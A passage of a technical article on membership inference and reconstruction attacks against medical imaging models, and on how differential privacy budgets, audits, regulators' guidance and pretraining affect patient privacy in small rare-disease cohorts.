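| DINOv2 | Larger | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO (radiology) | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
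| RAD-DINO | Larger | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

With the radiology encoder, the larger head was no better at diagnosis than the linear head, but it raised the number of highly exposed patients from about 150 to more than 6,000. Most of the increase came from long training. After five passes through the data, the larger head had an attack AUROC of 0.694, the same as the linear head. After 30 passes, its attack AUROC had risen to 0.907, but its accuracy on new patients had not improved.

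The radiology encoder's training data included CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treat its CheXpert results as an upper bound. On a second public collection, the attack AUROC still rose from 0.692 with the linear head to 0.810 with the larger head, and the share of highly exposed patients rose from 1.5% to 16.8%. Using each patient's most exposed image also raises the values, but not enough to explain the result, since 99% of patients had values below about 0.61 when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random.

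A linear head still left 1.4% of patients highly exposed, and it lacks the guarantee that differential privacy gives every patient. But a federation that trains a larger head for too long exposes patients without any benefit.

### Demographics and unusual findings

In Askari and Golnari's tests, patients were no easier to single out when the encoder registered their age, sex and race more clearly. They measured how well a linear model could read each characteristic from the encoded X-ray, then compared the result with that patient's exposure. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation was small enough to treat as zero, and the largest was 0.035. On the second collection, the only notable correlations were negative, meaning that patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed.

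They also removed the demographic information that a linear model could read. This did not lower the attack AUROC for the larger head on the radiology encoder, which was 0.907 before and 0.913 after. It did reduce some unfairness in diagnosis. On the biomedical encoder, the model had wrongly declared sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group, and this gap shrank from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. A federation that corrects its model for fairness therefore cannot assume that it has also protected patients' privacy.

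These results are compatible with the higher risk for minorities found in the *Nature* audit. An X-ray can show clearly that a patient is over 80 whether the training data include many other patients over 80 or few. Askari and Golnari included group size as a separate factor in their comparisons.

Unusual medical features predicted exposure better. Patients were more exposed if they had many findings, findings that occur in fewer than 5% of records, or X-rays with few close neighbours among other patients' X-rays. But all the measured features together explained only 7% to 30% of the variation between patients when exposure did not depend on a patient's single most exposed image. A finding in just under 5% of records is also common by rare-disease standards, since it could appear in hundreds of patients here.

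### Rare and distinctive are different things

Feldman's theory implies that accurate models have to memorise examples from very small subpopulations, but the rarest diseases are not necessarily the most exposed. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues adapted large medical image models to smaller private datasets. They measured how much the error on a chosen image fell when the image was part of the training data. Every combination of model and dataset showed some memorisation, but the rarest class was not the most memorised.

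Visual distinctiveness affected memorisation separately from class rarity. Parampottupadam and colleagues applied the same greyscale change to images from two similarly rare classes, and memorisation rose in one and fell in the other. In a balanced dataset, where no class was rare, the change raised the memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480. An image that looks unlike the others can evidently be enough to expose a patient, even one with a common disease.

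Carlini and colleagues' analysis of single images suggests why rarity alone is not enough to make a patient recognisable. The attack works best on an image that the network does badly on without training on it, but fits well after training. The only patient with a syndrome will usually meet the first condition, because the model cannot learn that diagnosis from anyone else's data. But if the model fails to learn the syndrome even from that patient, its predictions hardly change and the attacker has little to detect.

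A rare syndrome with striking features meets both conditions because a distinctive face or scan helps the model fit the patient, but a rare disease that looks like a common one may not. Each patient also makes less difference when many similar patients share the syndrome. This interpretation fits the results, though the experiments did not test it on rare syndromes.

Work on everyday photographs suggests a similar pattern. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that was 92% accurate on new images and found that the training images an attack could detect most reliably lay mainly at the edges of their classes. The researchers think that clear images with untypical details are the most vulnerable, while unclear images may be harder to attack. This is more a hypothesis than a measurement, because it is based partly on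 inspecting examples.

The closest test on very rare diagnoses was inconclusive. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model that generates sequences of medical codes, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. They gave it a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, then checked whether it produced a sensitive diagnosis such as a mental illness. It did so in two worrying cases, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, but each of these codes strongly suggests the sensitive diagnosis by itself, so a model could make the connection without memorising any patient.

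The same study ran a membership test on 10,000 patients and found no significant difference between members and non-members. The test used the model's probabilities for its least likely codes, without comparison models, and assessed the distribution as a whole. It could easily have missed a small number of highly exposed patients, which Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge by recommending testing individuals as well.

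### How reliable is a positive result?

Some researchers think published experiments make the likelihood-ratio attack look too powerful. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on more carefully trained networks. The training used stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting individual examples too closely, and in some cases started from a pretrained network. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

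| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Positive results that are correct if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Regularisation and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49% |

The last column uses a stricter threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. A real attacker has to set this threshold using comparison models, and it transfers poorly to the target model. With the best training, about half of the attacker's positive results would be wrong.

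For rare diseases, the share of candidates who are members can vary widely. In the X-ray example with a ratio of 20, a positive result raises a 1% chance of membership to 17%. If the attacker starts from 50%, perhaps because the person is known to attend a centre that took part, it raises the chance to 95%. The attack is therefore least reliable for strangers, although a positive result would reveal the most about their diagnoses.

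A patient who stands out enough can still be recognised even when the prior probability of membership is low. If the two averages were six standard deviations apart instead of three, a typical member's ratio would be about 66 million, high enough to make membership likely even with a prior probability of one in a million. This assumes that the distributions remain normal far from their centres, and a few hundred comparison models are too few to confirm that.

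Jebreel and Sánchez also found that different training runs exposed different images. When they repeated the same training 12 times with new random numbers, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 (7.6%) in all 12. The ranking of all images by exposure was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Hospitals can therefore use an audit to find a broad group of patients at higher risk, but they cannot conclude from one training run that a particular patient is safe.

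One suggested warning sign, which is easy to compute, is the model's average error on new data divided by its average error on the training data. Standard training on CIFAR-10 gave a ratio of 71, although accuracy on the two sets differed by only six percentage points. Regularisation reduced the ratio to 1.9. But because the ratio is based on averages, it could be near 1 for a federation even if a handful of patients remained exposed.

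It is unclear how far the reassuring results apply to medicine. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, so it has no equivalent of a rare disease. Pretraining also doesn't always help as much as it did on CIFAR-10. All the heads Askari and Golnari tested used pretrained encoders, yet one configuration still exposed more than half of the patients.

### Detecting a whole cohort

An attacker may not need to identify an individual if the cohort itself is revealing. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) attacked LORIS, a public logistic regression model on a US government website that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. They reconstructed its coefficients by querying the site and tried to tell which of six known patient cohorts its developers had used for training.

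The attack gave the correct cohort a probability of 99.4%. It also gave 81% to a cohort that came from the same original dataset but was used only for testing. This error disappeared when the attack used the published coefficients instead of the reconstructed ones. An attacker with imprecise information may mistake a similar group of patients for the one in the training data.

In a second experiment, they trained their own models either on 964 patients alone or on those patients plus a cohort of 35 with eight kinds of rare tumour. The attacker had to tell which models had been trained on the 35, a task where random guessing is right half the time.

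| Model | Attacker sees only yes or no | Attacker sees probabilities | Attacker sees parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| Neural network | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The averaged regression combines the coefficients from 20 rounds of three-fold cross-validation, a common way to make a model more stable. This removes random differences between training runs but leaves the steady shift that the extra patients cause. Averaging gave the attacker near-perfect success without making the model noticeably more accurate. LORIS had been developed with the same procedure.

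The result for the neural network is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Anyone who has a network's parameters can also calculate its probabilities, so having the parameters cannot leave an attacker worse off. But in the broader task of identifying all six cohorts, the attack on the neural networks was right 86% of the time with probabilities and only 63% with parameters. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues think the attack had difficulty extracting information from so many parameters, and a better attack might extract more.

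The attack also requires data from every candidate cohort, which outsiders often lack. For an attacker who has this data, detecting the cohort may narrow the search considerably. The 35 patients average about four per tumour type, so someone who knows that a neighbour was treated for cancer at the hospital concerned may need little more information to recognise them as a training member. Patient-level differential privacy is not designed to hide a group of this size, because the guarantee weakens from μ for one patient to 35μ for 35 patients. Client inference attacks on federations, which reveal which hospital took part, can have similar consequences.

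### What insiders can see

The attacks described so far target finished models. Inside a federation, the server and the member hospitals see more.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| Outside user | Diagnoses from the finished model, perhaps with probabilities |
| Outsider with a copy of the model | The final parameters |
| Member hospital | The shared model after every round, and its own updates |
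| Server with secure aggregation | The sum of all updates in every round |
| Server without secure aggregation | Every hospital's update in every round |

Access to a model's parameters may add little to an attack on a single patient if the attacker can already see exact probabilities. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work finding that a model's final error on a record is the strongest single sign of membership. Insiders probably gain more from seeing smaller groups of patients, and from seeing them repeatedly.

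A server without secure aggregation can attack each hospital's model separately. If a hospital has 20 of the federation's 1,000 patients, the server has to distinguish one patient's influence from that of 19 others, while an outsider has to distinguish it from that of 999. A positive result also shows where the patient received treatment. Secure aggregation removes this view, but not always from the other members. With two hospitals and no added noise, the first can recover the second's model from the weighted average w and its own model w₁:

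w₂ = (n·w − n₁·w₁) / n₂.

If the two sites that trained a model for collagen VI-related dystrophies used ordinary federated averaging, each could recover the other's model update. With more members, a hospital can recover only the average of all the others' updates.

Combining evidence from several models trained on the same patients can make those patients easier to recognise as training members. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) examines models trained for different tasks on the same medical images. An attack on a model that estimated patients' age was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.521), but attacking it together with models for other tasks substantially increased the risk. The models did not need to share an architecture. The paper warns that models which each pass a privacy audit may still expose patients when combined.

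The same reasoning applies to the rounds of federated training. Suppose training on a record shifts the model's value for it by half a standard deviation in each round, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. If 16 rounds gave independent evidence, the combined shift would be two standard deviations and the AUROC 0.92. Successive models are not independent, because each starts from the last, so the real gain would be smaller. None of the attack studies above measured this gain in a medical federation.

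Member hospitals are also unusually well equipped for the likelihood-ratio attack. They already have the model and can train others on similar data, so they need only the person's record, which they may hold if the patient was also treated there. To imitate another hospital's training, a member can start from the shared model of any round and continue training with and without the record.

A doctor who holds the record usually knows the diagnosis already, so a successful attack would mostly reveal that the patient was also treated elsewhere or joined a study. The danger is greater if someone steals a member institution's login or copies its files. That person would have the models from every round and comparable patient data, and could use them to test whether records from other sources were in the training data.

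## How much protection a given privacy budget gives

Differential privacy limits the success of every membership inference attack, including those not yet invented. The limit is low at ε = 1, but at the budgets of around 8 that many medical studies use, it depends on details that papers often leave out.

### From a budget to a detection rate

An attacker examines a model and decides whether a certain patient's data was in the training set. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If the patient's data was used, the trained model falls in S with a probability equal to the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these two probabilities into the definition of differential privacy gives

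TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

If the attacker tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ is negligible, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 0.27%, and ε = 3 limits it to 2%. At ε = 8 the bound is almost 300%, so it does not restrict the attacker. Swapping the two datasets in the definition gives a second bound, which is 99.97% at ε = 8.

Gaussian noise protects patients better than a single pair of ε and δ suggests. In the test that defines μ, the attacker sees one number, centred on 0 for non-members and on μ for members, and does best by answering "member" above some threshold. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09. If μ = 1, a member's number has to land 2.09 standard deviations above its average to exceed that, which happens 1.8% of the time. In general,

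TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

The table compares the two limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | μ for the same noise | Highest TPR according to ε and δ | Highest TPR according to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4.4 | 1 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 1.7 | No useful limit | 8% |
| 16.7 | 3 | No useful limit | 46% |

If a paper reports only ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, readers therefore cannot rule out a nearly perfect attack, even if the paper's noise limits attackers to 8%. Reporting μ, or the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, would let readers calculate this lower limit.

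All these limits apply to the unit of privacy, which may be a single image rather than a patient. In the Aachen chest X-ray study, the loosest budget limits the true-positive rate to about 7% for one image, but only to 99.97% for a patient with four images.

### What a positive result is worth

The probability that a positive result is correct also depends on the prior probability of membership. If 1% of 100,000 candidates are members and μ = 1, an attack as strong as the guarantee allows flags 18 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so only about 16% of its positive results are correct.

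| Candidates who are members | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 44% |
| 10% | 35% | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

An attacker can be more certain by flagging fewer people as members. At μ = 1, with a 1% prior probability of membership and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, up to 36% of the people flagged are members, but the attack finds only about one member in 1,800.

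The prior probability of membership is often higher for rare diseases, because a federation may enrol a large share of all patients with the disease. Suppose a colleague has noticed someone's symptoms and thinks there is a 50% chance that they have a certain syndrome. The colleague also knows that a training set contains 60% of the country's patients with the syndrome and nobody else. The prior is then 30%. With μ = 1, a positive result can raise it to 89%, which raises the probability of the syndrome from 50% to 92%. For a common disease, a study might enrol one patient in 500, so the prior would stay low even if the colleague were sure of the diagnosis.

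Still, at most 1.8% of members would produce such a result, which is less than one person on average in a cohort of 50. A small μ protects patients mainly by making a convincing result unlikely, though one remains possible.

### Why δ = 1/n is too large

Many studies set δ close to 1/n, where n is the number of training patients. With 150,000 X-rays this gives a δ below 0.00001, but with 50 patients it gives 0.02. Because δ is added to the limit on the true-positive rate, a δ of 0.02 raises that limit from 0.27% to 2.27% for ε = 1 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A δ of 1/n would also permit an algorithm that publishes, on average, one patient's complete record.

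The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns about this kind of failure in its draft guidelines (NIST, 2023). It advises developers to avoid designing algorithms around ε and δ where possible, and to prefer Rényi, Gaussian or zero-concentrated differential privacy (which is closely related to the other two). None of these definitions allows an algorithm to publish a complete record, even with a small probability.

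With Gaussian noise, choosing a larger δ lowers the reported ε without changing the protection. At μ = 1, raising δ from 10⁻⁵ to 0.02 lowers ε from 4.4 to 2.0. So a small federation that follows the custom of setting δ to 1/n can report less than half the ε of a large one for the same protection. NIST considers δ = 10⁻⁵ reasonable in most cases for conversions to (ε, δ), and wants developers to publish the original parameters so that others can redo the calculation.

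Setting δ = 1/n gives 0.0001 for a dataset of 10,000 patients, which can look small enough for a cohort of 50 who share a rare syndrome. But if a hospital trains on only its own 50 patients and uses the same rule, δ is 0.02. Using the same small, fixed δ at every site avoids this problem.

### The cost of choosing the settings

The privacy budget also has to cover tuning, the trial runs in which developers choose settings such as the learning rate. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that many academic papers are not rigorous about differential privacy, and lists tuning among the steps that developers have to adjust or account for. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) also treats tuning under a privacy constraint as a separate challenge.

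Repeated training runs can greatly weaken privacy protection. Ten runs with μ = 1 each have a combined μ of √10, or about 3.2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who could see all ten models could achieve a true-positive rate of up to 53%, compared with 1.8% for one model. Keeping the total at μ = 1 would require a μ of 0.32 for each run, which would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio, kμ/√d, as much as shrinking a cohort from 50 patients to 16.

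When hospitals train several models to choose the best settings, each run adds to the total privacy loss. Claiming a smaller total requires a separate proof, even if the hospitals release only the best model. A federation can avoid the extra privacy loss by fixing its settings in advance or choosing them on public data. Small cohorts would benefit most, though public data that resembles a rare disease may be hard to find.

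### Very large budgets and image reconstruction

Some researchers think the usual limits assume an unrealistically strong attacker. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) asked how much noise it takes to stop an attacker from reconstructing training images. They used more than a million radiology images, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of the liver.

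Their attacker is a dishonest server in a federation that controls the design of the network and the training settings.

1. The server puts an extra layer in front of the network and sets the batch size to one, so that images do not overlap.
2. A hospital computes the gradient for one image and sends it back.
3. In the extra layer, the gradient for each weight is a pixel's value multiplied by the gradient for the layer's bias, which is an added constant. Dividing one gradient by the other gives the pixel.

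The attack recovered nearly every image perfectly without noise, but none with differential privacy, even at an ε of a billion. An attack counted as successful if the recovered image was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure.

The table gives the results for the two smaller collections. For skin lesions, performance is the Matthews correlation between predicted and true classes, which is 0 for guessing. For liver tumours, it is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and the true outline. The risk columns show the theoretical limit on the share of images that an attacker with access to the dataset could reconstruct.

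| ε | Skin lesions: performance | Skin lesions: highest risk | Liver tumours: performance | Liver tumours: highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 18% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22% | 5.6% | 74% |
| 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 29.7% | 100% |
| No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 28.4% | 100% |

Models trained with a privacy budget of ε = 10⁹ did as well as those trained without noise. On the large radiology collection, the correlation was 65.0% at ε = 1, 70.8% at ε = 10¹² and 71.8% without differential privacy. On the 131 liver scans, the dataset closest in size to a rare-disease cohort, the model was practically unable to outline a tumour at any budget with a meaningful theoretical limit.

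When the server controlled the network's design but used the normal batch size of 3,328, it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the radiology images, even without noise. This attack is stronger than most real ones, because a hospital that inspected the network would notice the extra layer it adds. Ziller and colleagues still conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

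The noise at ε = 10¹⁵ was too weak to protect all the liver scans, and the attack recovered 39% of them with an error of at most 10%. The researchers chose the network, batch size and other settings by searching on the same data at ε = 8, but each reported ε is for a single training run and excludes that search. For the radiology images, the guarantee covers one image rather than one patient, and the researchers did not know how many images each patient had contributed.

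### Why reconstruction says little about membership

Recognising an image takes far less information than reconstructing it. In the skin-lesion experiment, the noise multiplier for the attack at ε = 10⁹ was 0.02. If the gradient for one image has 150,000 entries and a total length equal to the clipping norm C, a typical entry is about 0.0026C. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.02C, almost eight times as much. An image reconstructed from such a gradient would be mostly noise.

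But a server that already has the image can calculate its exact gradient and look for that pattern across all 150,000 entries at once. The pattern has length C, and the noise along it has a standard deviation of only 0.02C, so the image's presence shifts the result by 50 standard deviations. The server can therefore tell that the patient took part, even though the same noise would hide the image from a server that didn't already have it.

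An outsider who sees only the finished model has a harder task. Ziller and colleagues did not measure how well membership inference would work against their models, but they acknowledge that stricter budgets remain relevant where patients need protection against it. This applies to a cohort in which everyone has the same rare disease, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

### The dispute over large values of ε

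The case for large budgets rests mainly on what attackers can do in practice. In the preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), Ziller and colleagues argue that someone who already holds a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model. They also argue that learning whether a patient's data was used in training reveals much less than an image would, and they call the additional information minimal. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the US census, argues that the original definition of differential privacy, with δ = 0, can overstate the risk even against extremely powerful attackers. Hospitals may also use no noise at all if they consider the drawbacks of strict budgets too great.

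However, a large ε does not guarantee protection against better attacks. Ziller and colleagues accept this. They have no theoretical limit for their realistic attacker, warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget, and recommend a very high budget only if the alternative is no privacy protection. They also report that other researchers consider even budgets of 8 to 32 meaningless. NIST's draft takes a middle position, describing ε of at most 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20. The higher values may provide meaningful privacy in some situations, but experiments show that they do not always do so.

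The argument that attackers have little motive is weak for rare diseases, because the record an attacker holds may not reveal the diagnosis, as with the blood tests behind SCORPIO. A photograph of a face, for example, is easy to get, but a stranger may not recognise the syndrome in it. Learning whether the photograph was in the training data could then reveal the diagnosis.

A large privacy budget is still better than no differential privacy. In the dementia experiment on client inference, noise far too weak for a useful guarantee reduced the attack's success to about chance. However, a hospital that uses such weak noise is relying on tests of known attacks, and those tests are unreliable in small cohorts.

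### What an audit can detect with few patients

Researchers have rarely tried membership inference on medical models trained with DP-SGD. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists 17 studies that tested attacks on some form of differential privacy in medicine. Eight tried membership inference, and most of the others tried to recover images or sensitive attributes, or to identify patients in released data. The review's table of attacks lists five of the eight as using DP-SGD, but another table lists two of those five, on genomic data and health records, as using Laplace noise, an alternative to DP-SGD. That leaves three studies, one each on chest CT, chest X-rays and tabular data.

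An audit can show that a privacy guarantee is false. The auditor runs an attack on known members and non-members and measures its true-positive and false-positive rates. Rearranging the first inequality shows that ε must be at least

ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If this exceeds the stated budget by more than chance allows, the software or the accounting has an error. One possible mistake is leaving batch normalisation in the network.

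With few patients, even a perfect attack gives only a weak lower bound on ε. Suppose an attack identifies all 20 members of a cohort and wrongly accuses none of 20 non-members. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could still be as low as 83% and the false-positive rate as high as 17%. The audit therefore shows only that ε is at least 1.6, although the model may offer no protection at all.

| Members tested, with as many non-members | Highest ε that a perfect attack can prove |
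|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |

A failed membership-inference attack is also weak evidence of protection in a small cohort. If it finds none of 20 members, its true-positive rate could still be 14%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of non-members, since an attack with that rate could still make no errors among 3,000. A federation may have enough patients with other conditions, but they are poor substitutes for non-members with the same rare disease, because an attack that only detected the disease would appear to detect membership.

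Auditors can get more evidence by retraining. If they train 200 models, half with a particular patient and half without, that patient provides 200 tests, enough to prove an ε of up to 3.3. They can also add invented patients with extreme values, because the guarantee has to hold for any record. Both methods require many training runs, and they test the training procedure rather than the particular model that the hospitals release. Publishing detailed results about real patients can also leak information.

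### What NIST and European regulators ask for

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of NIST's guidance for organisations that have to judge claims about differential privacy. In the draft, NIST says the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε, and recommends protecting all of a person's data by default. It also says that guarantees with different units or different values of δ are not directly comparable, which would rule out direct comparisons between most of the medical results above. NIST also warns in the draft that differential privacy does not reduce the risk from other, unprotected releases of the same data, such as a published case report on a patient in the cohort.

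In NIST's announcement of the final version, co-author Gary Howarth says that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise. DP-SGD gives every patient the same formal limit, so adding noise would mean choosing a stricter budget for everyone, which would probably reduce accuracy most for the small groups it is meant to protect.

The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For each person in the training set, the likelihood of obtaining their personal data, whether directly from the model or through queries, must be insignificant. A low average risk is therefore not enough if a few patients with unusual conditions remain exposed.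 The regulation continues to apply to a model that fails this test, but the model is not banned.

The EDPB sets no maximum ε. It asks authorities to check, among other things:

- whether developers used effective methods such as differential privacy, and whether audits confirmed that they implemented them as planned
- who tested the model against attacks such as membership inference, when and how, and with what results
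- the ratio of training data to parameters, with an analysis of how it affects the model
- what the developers told users of the model about the remaining risks

Under the Opinion, successful tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The Opinion allows the amount of testing to depend on who has access to the model, so a public model may need more testing than one that only a hospital's staff can use.

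The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) come closer to the logic of differential privacy. They are a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*. One way to show that an inference depends on a person's data is to compare the output produced with that person's record to the output produced without it. If the inference works equally well in both, it comes from knowledge about the population and does not count against anonymity. The guidelines define a record as everything in the data known to relate to one individual, which corresponds to patient-level privacy.

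The EDPB also wants organisations to assess anonymity separately for each party that may have access. If each hospital in a federation adds full noise, μ is lower for an outsider than for the server, so the same training run could pass the assessment for an outsider but fail it for the server.

This test works poorly for very small cohorts because facts about the disease are hard to separate from facts about the patients. If a federation includes almost every living patient with a disease, the cohort also has almost no wider population to represent.

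## Methods that reduce the loss for small cohorts

A federation can change very little to improve a model for a small cohort at the same level of privacy. In the ratio kμ/√d, the disease limits the number of patients k and the privacy budget fixes μ, so most proposed methods reduce d, the number of trained parameters, or change how DP-SGD combines the patients' gradients. Others give patients different levels of protection, release synthetic records, or replace differential privacy with restrictions on who can use the model. Most of the experiments used groups of several hundred images or more, so conclusions about a cohort of 20 or 50 patients are largely inferred.

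### Starting from a pretrained network

In pretraining, a network learns general features before training on the private data. Developers train it on a large outside dataset, then use the resulting parameters as the starting point for DP-SGD. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* compares five starting points for a network with 49.5 million parameters. The researchers trained it on each of five chest X-ray collections, with 591,884 images in total, to recognise four abnormalities and the absence of any finding.

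The table gives AUROCs as percentages. All figures except those for the smallest collection are averages over the five collections. The worst group is the sex or age band with the lowest AUROC.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Smallest collection, ε ≤ 1 | Worst group, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 63.9 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
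| Everyday photographs, without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 87.1 | 82.1 | 90.5 | 78.2 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels and privacy | 84.4 | 77.2 | 85.4 | 69.7 |

Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, worked better than pretraining on labelled photographs, but pretraining on chest X-rays helped more. The X-rays helped most on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, pretraining on X-rays instead of labelled photographs raised AUROC by 31 points at ε ≤ 1 and by 6 points without differential privacy.

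These gains probably overstate what pretraining can do for a rare disease. The X-ray pretraining used labels for the same five categories that the network later had to recognise, and the researchers kept its final layer, so the network could already make the diagnoses when private training began. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best model came after the first pass through the data, and all seven had started from X-ray pretraining. A federation studying a new syndrome would not have a network already trained to diagnose it. The researchers also used a different learning rate for the X-ray networks in private training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the starting point.

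Self-supervised pretraining on X-rays might suit rare diseases better because it needs no diagnostic labels. The study could not test this because no public model pretrained this way existed for its network architecture.

The fairness results also favour X-ray pretraining. Privacy lowered the worst group's AUROC by 5.9 points with X-ray pretraining and by 17.7 points with pretraining on labelled photographs. The gap between the best and worst age bands is misleading here. It grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points with X-rays but shrank from 6.6 to 6.2 with photographs, because the photograph-based model got much worse for everyone. Results by age are imprecise for the smallest collection, where only about 480 of the 3,000 test images have a recorded age.

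Pretraining can also save privacy budget. At ε ≤ 1, the network pretrained on X-rays reached its best validation result after using two-thirds of the budget on average. The researchers chose that stopping point after training had ended, so the privacy guarantee is still that of the whole run. Developers could keep the saving by fixing a shorter run in advance.

### Training only a small part of it

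With a pretrained network, a federation can leave most of the parameters unchanged and add noise only to the rest. The simplest version trains only the head, the final layer that turns the network's features into diagnoses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also leaves the original parameters unchanged, but adds small trainable matrices beside many of the layers so the features can change slightly.

The study compared both with full training from three starting points, on two collections and at two privacy budgets, for a total of 12 comparisons. The third column of the table gives the value of k at which signal equals noise when μ = 1.

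| What DP-SGD trains | Parameters | Patients needed by the formula | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 49.5 million | about 7,000 | – |
| LoRA and head | 2.17 million | about 1,500 | +4.3 points |
| Head only | 3,845 | 62 | +2.1 points |

LoRA beat full training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and training only the head did so in ten. The head's ratio is 24 times as high as LoRA's, so by the formula it should have done much better than LoRA. It did not, probably because a head can only recombine features the network already has. Lowering d helps only as long as the model can still represent what it needs to learn.

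With X-ray pretraining, LoRA roughly halved the drop in AUROC caused by strict privacy. At ε ≤ 1, AUROC was 1.8 points below the non-private model's on one collection and 2.5 on the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.5 when DP-SGD trained the whole network.

A head for one new disease on this network would need 769 parameters, one for each of the network's 768 features and a constant. Signal and noise would be equal at 28 patients if μ = 1, or at about 100 if ε = 1. If 16 hospitals each added the full noise, the figure for μ = 1 would rise from 28 to about 110. Some rare-disease federations could have this many patients, but none could have 7,000. Askari and Golnari found that a small head also exposed far fewer patients, even without noise.

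The formal guarantee still holds, because DP-SGD works the same way however many parameters it trains. But the guarantee in this study covers individual images rather than patients, and every training set had at least 12,000 images. The closest test on tens of patients is the speech study by Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, in which pretraining on healthy speakers recovered most of the lost accuracy in a cohort of 50 Parkinson's patients and 50 controls.

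### When the public data is patient data

The privacy budget for a pretrained model usually covers only the second stage of training. The everyday photographs used in pretraining came from the web, but the chest X-rays came from emergency department patients, and ordinary pretraining gives those patients no privacy guarantee. If a patient with a rare disease is in both the pretraining data and the federation, differential privacy protects only the second use of their data, and the first may already be enough for an attacker to recognise them.

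One answer is to pretrain with DP-SGD as well. Doing this on the same 153,255 X-rays, at ε = 7.93 per image, produced the last row of the first table. It lowered AUROC by about 5 points but still outperformed self-supervised pretraining on photographs in 18 of the 20 combinations of collection and privacy budget.

However, the protection is modest, and a patient with four images would get hardly any, as in the Aachen study at nearly the same privacy budget. Losses were also uneven across patient groups. The worst group lost 8.5 points compared with ordinary X-ray pretraining, and the gap between age bands was 7.2 points, the widest among the five starting points.

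Public data may also differ too much from the federation's patients. When the researchers tested on a hospital that had contributed no training data, X-ray pretraining led for four of the five collections at ε ≤ 1. The fifth collection came mainly from intensive care, and on it networks pretrained on labelled photographs scored 67.4, compared with 66.2 for those pretrained on emergency-department X-rays. A syndrome that no pretraining image shows could be harder still. Pretraining may teach the network the general appearance of a chest or a face, but the network has to learn the syndrome's distinguishing features from the k patients alone.

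### Clipping groups differently

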